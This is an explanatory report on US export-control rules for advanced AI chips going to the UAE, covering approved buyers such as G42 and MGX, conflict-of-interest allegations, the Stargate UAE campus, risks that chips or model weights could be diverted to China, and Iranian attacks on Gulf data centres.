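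Leaving D:4 would by itself have freed every company in the UAE from the chip licence requirement. BIS prevented that by naming the UAE in the requirement and then exempting particular buyers. The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user of a shipment are on the approved list. Some of those on the list may also receive other sensitive goods, such as military items, satellites and thermal cameras, under an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization.

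| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips | Strategic Trade Authorization | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed | Yes | None stated |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed | Yes | None stated |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence needed | No | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX | Licence needed, with favourable review | No | Not applicable |
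| State-owned companies and other unlisted firms | Licence needed | No | Not applicable |

State ownership therefore doesn't in itself exempt a buyer from needing a licence. The armed forces can import Nvidia's best chips without one, but ADNOC, the state oil company, can't. The rule extends the American companies' approval to their subsidiaries in general, but extends G42's only to those it names. It names G42 Cloud and Core42, but not Khazna, the group's data centre operator, or Inception42, its AI software company.

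An unlisted company can ask BIS to add it to the list. BIS weighs the company's record of compliance, and the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. Even approved buyers remain subject to older bans on particular users and uses, such as weapons programmes. The National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) therefore warns against press reports suggesting that the whole country can get controlled goods without a licence.

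Access to the most powerful chips also depended on an undertaking by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) not to enforce the Biden rule's worldwide licence requirement against approved buyers. The requirement was still on the books in July 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it that November. The same rule imposed new licence requirements on five countries where BIS saw a high risk of diversion, but not on the UAE. It also restricted data centres anywhere that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, which gives G42 a further reason to be careful about its customers.

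### Official reasons and the Trump family's business

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the July rule mainly by the UAE's value as an ally. The United States had named the country a Major Defense Partner in 2024, and BIS credited it with a key role in Operation Epic Fury, part of the 2026 war with Iran. BIS also cited trade, investment and the UAE's own export controls. Its *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) adds that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of matching investments. The Wall Street Journal reported that Tahnoun had approached the White House directly after the war began.

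Democrats in Congress suspect another reason. Four days before Trump took office in January 2025, a company associated with Tahnoun bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, for $500 million. The Senate Democrats' report, which draws on press investigations, puts the Trump family's immediate share at $187 million or more. At least $31 million went to the family of Steve Witkoff, a co-founder of the business whom Trump had picked as his Middle East envoy. Peng Xiao and G42's general counsel, Martin Edelman, then joined World Liberty's board.

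A second deal followed in May 2025, the same month as the chip framework. MGX invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and paid in USD1, World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem for one dollar. The issuer holds money against the tokens and can keep the interest. Bloomberg calculated that a 4 per cent return on $2 billion would bring in $80 million a year, with about $30 million going to the Trump family.

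The Senate Democrats count ten decisions that favoured the UAE after the World Liberty purchase and argue that these raise the possibility of "pay to play". Helberg rejected that argument at the February hearing, saying that the UAE could have obtained the technology anyway because the United States wants to export AI chips. According to TNW, there has been no official finding of improper conduct.

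Helberg's answer is most convincing for the withdrawal of the Biden rule, which helped dozens of countries whose rulers had bought nothing from the Trumps. It is less convincing for MGX, because BIS explained why it favoured the UAE but not why it promised one investment firm favourable consideration. That promise appears in a single sentence near the end of the rule's explanation. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to testify about it. There may be an innocent explanation, since MGX finances data centres and would need chips for them. The sequence of payments and decisions can't show whether one caused the other, but a president whose family earns money from a foreign official's investments will be suspected of acting on that interest whenever he helps the official's companies.

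### Becoming an American company

G42's approval ends on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. In its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote that if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to keep their status. BIS did not define the phrase, which could mean registering in the United States, moving the headquarters there or having mostly American owners. It described the eight American companies as "U.S.-headquartered", which suggests that the location of the head office may matter more than ownership, but G42 can't safely plan a sale or a move on that basis.

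G42 seems to be exploring changes to its ownership. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that it was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). Century summarises two Bloomberg reports from early September. Bloomberg first reported that G42 had held exploratory talks about raising billions of dollars from outside investors, then on 4 September that executives had discussed selling a majority stake to American companies, partly to protect the supply of chips. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment on confidential discussions.

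American ownership would make it politically harder to cut G42 off, but BIS could still do so legally. TNW overstates what G42 would gain when it argues that American ownership would turn "a licence into a property right" as the only arrangement that would never need renewing. The eight American companies' access has no end date, but it depends on the same list, which BIS can rewrite.

Microsoft's and Silver Lake's stakes have not been enough to make G42's access permanent. A majority sale would give American shareholders the final say over the company that builds and runs much of Abu Dhabi's computing infrastructure, so the UAE would be giving up control of data centres for a steadier supply of chips. A new American subsidiary might let the UAE keep more control, if it could hold the chips while the parent stayed Emirati-owned, but BIS would have to accept it as a "U.S. company". Otherwise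 G42 can reapply. Given the 30 days allowed for a decision, it would need to file by early March 2027 to be reasonably sure of an answer before its approval lapses.

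## What is Stargate UAE, and can it be protected from diversion and attack?

Many of the chips that G42 and its American partners can now import will go to one building site outside Abu Dhabi. On 15 May 2025, President Trump and Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed unveiled plans there for a 5-gigawatt "UAE-US AI Campus" covering 10 square miles (26 square kilometres). A gigawatt is about the output of one large nuclear reactor. The campus will run on nuclear, solar and gas power, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). A week later, OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced the first part, a 1-gigawatt cluster. The cluster will cost $30 billion, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

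### Who builds it and who will use it

G42 is building Stargate UAE through Khazna, its data centre company. OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle will operate it. According to Converge Digest, Nvidia is supplying its GB300 systems, Cisco is providing the networking and security equipment, and the Japanese investment group SoftBank is backing the project.

The two governments reserved the campus's compute for American "hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies, and for approved cloud providers. The chip framework of May 2025 would similarly send 80 per cent of the chips to projects in the UAE managed by American companies and 20 per cent to G42, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. G42 will therefore probably be the landlord for most of the campus and run only a smaller part of it.

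The final customers are less clear. OpenAI expects the site to serve users within 2,000 miles, an area with up to half the world's population, and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, wants to export AI services from it. But G42 did not name any overseas customers or forecast export revenue in its announcement, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

The first 200 megawatts are late by the developers' own timetable. In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of Mubadala, said they would be ready in the third quarter of 2026 and that more than 5,000 people were working on the site, according to The National (2025). In late October 2026 G42 still expected this phase to start that year but gave no date. On 17 November a paid press release on IT Business Net, *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), described it as "supposed to be live this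 year". Nothing suggests it was running by then. In October 2025 G42 expected to finish the full gigawatt in three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025).

### How many chips, and how much electricity?

The number of chips a site can hold depends on how much power each one needs, including its share of the cooling and networking. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300, can fill a 100-megawatt data centre, which is about 2.9 kilowatts per chip. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) gives a figure of 2.5 million processors for the full campus, or 2 kilowatts each.

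| Capacity | Chips at 2.9 kW each | Chips at 2 kW each |
|---|---|---|
| 200 megawatts (first phase) | 70,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 gigawatt (Stargate UAE) | 350,000 | 500,000 |
| 5 gigawatts (full campus) | 1.75 million | 2.5 million |

The lower estimates are probably closer. Il Foglio's total is exactly five years of imports at 500,000 chips a year, so it may come from the terms of the deal rather than the design of the buildings. Even on the lower estimate, the 35,000 chips that G42 received permission to buy in November 2025 would fill only half of the first phase, though they are more than eight times as many as TII used to train Falcon-180B.

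At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Proportionally, Stargate UAE would add about 5 per cent to national demand, and its first phase 1 per cent. The country can probably absorb that, but the full campus would need power stations on a scale that few countries have built for a single customer.

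### Smuggled chips

American critics of the project fear that China will gain access to chips it can't legally buy. The simplest way would be for someone to steal or resell them. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, dismissed this danger in May 2025, saying that AI servers are "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase" (The National, 2025). He is largely right about working data centres. Nvidia sells GB300 chips in racks of 72, so the first phase would contain about a thousand racks, and an inspector with the delivery records could count them. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities.

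Counting racks in Abu Dhabi can't detect chips that are diverted before they arrive. The UAE is one of the world's main shipping hubs, and BIS acknowledged in the Federal Register that illicit buyers might exploit its transport links. The middlemen who handle a shipment don't have to be on the approved list, but anyone in the chain breaks American law if they deal in goods while aware of a "high probability" of a violation, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). That rule gives honest dealers a reason to ask questions, but smugglers will ignore it, and they would find it easier to use small importers than Stargate UAE.

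### Chinese customers

A Chinese company can also rent computing time on chips over a network. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that companies headquartered in China need a licence to receive advanced chips wherever they operate, according to Wise (2026), so a Chinese firm's Dubai subsidiary can't simply buy them. But renting doesn't move a chip, and American officials had mostly limited it through conditions in export licences. Just Security warned that these limits disappeared in July for approved buyers, who no longer needed licences. The BIS rule of November 2026 partly filled this gap by restricting large rentals to Chinese companies.

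The main safeguard is checking each customer's identity. OpenAI and Oracle would do this at Stargate UAE, and G42 does it in its own cloud. G42 also monitors its data centres for changes in computing load that might mean a customer is training a very large model, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). These methods should stop a Chinese company that rents openly, but they are much weaker against a shell company in a third country with a hidden Chinese owner, or a customer that spreads its work over many small accounts. Disguised rental is probably the most likely way for China to use the compute, because it is cheap and an inspector counting the chips would find none missing.

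G42 has responded to these concerns with a compliance system it calls the Regulated Technology Environment. It controls who can enter a data centre or log in to its machines, screens staff and records what they do. In February 2026, G42 promised a monitoring system that would add a "common operating picture", a continuous record of where its American chips are and how they are being used. It plans to verify each chip's location and track computing use cryptographically, which should make the records hard to falsify. G42's announcement doesn't explain how the location check would work. One method is to time a chip's replies to servers in known places, which limits how far away the chip can be because no signal travels faster than light.

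Jacob Helberg of the State Department said the plan could be "unprecedented", according to Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*. After a meeting with Emirati officials in March 2026, his department described the existing compliance system as operational but said that G42 and its partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The common operating picture is the best part of the system, and it may not exist yet. Senate Banking Democrats also object that G42 is helping to set the standard by which Washington will judge it.

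G42 designed its safeguards to satisfy licence conditions that no longer apply to its new chips. Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, argues that the July rule will still strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). G42 has a strong reason to keep the safeguards for now, because its approval expires in April 2027. That incentive would weaken if BIS made the approval permanent without the old conditions.

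### Stolen models

Running OpenAI's models in the UAE requires having their weights, or parameters, on machines there. Anyone who copied these files could run the models in China without OpenAI's permission. Copying leaves the original in place, so OpenAI might never notice the theft.

G42 uses only Western hardware, encrypts its computing systems and keeps them physically separate from cameras and cooling equipment, through which hackers might get in. It bars Chinese nationals from working in its data centres. It also hired contractors who work for the US Department of Defense to attack its defences and find weaknesses, according to Semafor. These are serious measures, although the ban on Chinese staff is crude, since an intelligence service can recruit people of any nationality.

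Researchers from CSIS, a Washington think tank, toured a G42 data centre for *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*. G42 and Microsoft told them that its security matched normal American commercial standards. The researchers found no evidence against that claim, but they doubted that commercial security in either country would be enough against a hostile state. Visitors can check locks and procedures, but they can't tell whether an expert attacker is already inside the network. American operators make Stargate UAE safer than a site that G42 runs alone, because OpenAI has a strong incentive to prevent the theft of its most valuable property.

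### Leaked know-how and the Huawei allegation

Controls on chips and files do little to stop engineers from passing on what they know. The most serious allegation against G42 is of this kind. According to Middle East Eye, the Financial Times' sources said that G42 gave Huawei technology, including software to optimise missiles' flight, which China used to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. American agencies received the intelligence in 2022. It was unclear whether G42 knew that the Chinese military would use the technology, and the UAE may not have broken any law.

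FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, repeated the allegation in a policy brief but relied on the same newspaper report, so the brief doesn't corroborate the allegation. The intelligence remains secret. Some evidence favours G42. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that an intelligence operation had helped to ease American suspicions of the company, according to The Jerusalem Post. NDTV's account of the same story said Sheikh Tahnoun had also agreed to outside compliance checks.

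If the missile allegation is true, the transfer took place before G42 broke with its Chinese suppliers and before most of its current safeguards existed. But those safeguards protect data centres and wouldn't stop an employee elsewhere in the company from sending software to a business partner. Two weeks before the Financial Times article, G42 told Semafor that its system gave "verifiable assurance against diversion or misuse". That is a reasonable claim about chips, but it doesn't address the allegation about software. Just Security and the Senate Democrats both oppose the deal, but neither names a proven case of AI chips reaching China through G42.

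### Is it wise to build there?

Supporters of the project think the United States would lose more by staying away. Tarun Chhabra, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, called Microsoft's investment in G42 a "positive development" because it pushed out Huawei, according to Fortune (2024). In this view, a Gulf state that can't buy American technology will turn to China, and Chinese companies will then build its networks and train its engineers. The New Lines Institute (2026) argues that tiered security rules can allow more data centres while preventing diversion.

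There are commercial benefits too. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected American cloud companies to use G42's chips as well as their own, which would ease a shortage of compute in the United States. The UAE also agreed to invest in OpenAI's American data centres. In the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, Yousef Al Otaiba, the ambassador in Washington, said "We are not hedging" about the country's choice of American technology.

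Critics reply that compute is a source of national power and should stay in the United States or with its closest allies. Just Security argues that the Trump administration gave away control over compute without obtaining new security commitments or visible concessions on China. Emirati officials had reportedly promised only that G42 would become an American company. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, wrote in May 2025 that the plan could undermine "building the AI future in America".

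The critics also doubt that the UAE has chosen the United States over China. After the chip approvals of November 2025, a former senior American official told Middle East Eye, "I don't think the UAE is going to be loyal to the US." In 2021 the Biden administration had pressed the UAE to stop work on a Chinese port project near Abu Dhabi, which American officials suspected had a military purpose. Leaked intelligence suggested in 2023 that the work was continuing.

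The supporters have a good case about G42, which has given up its Chinese hardware suppliers, but a weaker one about the country as a whole. Their warning that the UAE would otherwise turn to China is also less convincing for the best AI chips than for telephone networks, since Peng Xiao said that Chinese companies were not the leaders in AI. The United States would keep considerable influence in any dispute, because a data centre of Nvidia chips needs Nvidia's software and, after a few years, its newer chips. But it couldn't easily take back the chips already in Abu Dhabi, which matters more as the campus grows.

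### Missiles and drones

The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, showed that data centres in the Gulf were vulnerable to attack, a danger that had received much less attention than China. After American and Israeli airstrikes, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. Iranian missiles hit Amazon's Bahrain sites again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed.

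Iran has threatened Stargate UAE directly. In April its armed forces released a video with a map of the supposed location and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been targeted by Iran during the war. American air defences nearby may help protect the data centre, but the base also draws fire to the area.

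Reuters, citing six people familiar with the matter, reported on 11 September that the UAE was revising the project. The first phase would go ahead at its current site, with some added protection. The rest would probably move from a single campus to a network of sites across the country. Officials were considering underground buildings, and sites inside the northern mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The new designs also include drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, and probably blast-resistant concrete, backup power and backup cooling.

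G42 replied that work was "progressing as planned" and that it continuously reviewed the details. Both accounts could be true, since G42 can keep building the first phase while the government rethinks the others. Satellite images from before Reuters' report also suggested that construction was continuing, according to Just Security. Reuters couldn't establish how close the new plan was to approval, or how it would affect the cost and timetable.

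The war has already weakened the business case. Before the war, a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months to connect in the UAE, compared with two years in the United States. According to an analysis in Just Security, returns in the UAE would probably fall below those in the United States if a project faced a six-month delay, a 10 per cent rise in construction costs (excluding computing equipment) and annual war insurance at 0.5 per cent of the investment. That insurance would cost $150 million a year for a $30 billion project. A G42 executive told Semafor that the conflict was also deterring skilled workers from coming.

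Dispersal would limit the damage from any one strike, but scattered sites would suit everyday use of AI better than training, because training a very large model works best when all the chips are close together. Scattered sites would also need more power lines and cooling plants, and much of this equipment can't go underground. American inspectors would have more places to check for missing chips, including, if the mountain plan goes ahead, bunkers that hold the Emirati military's data.
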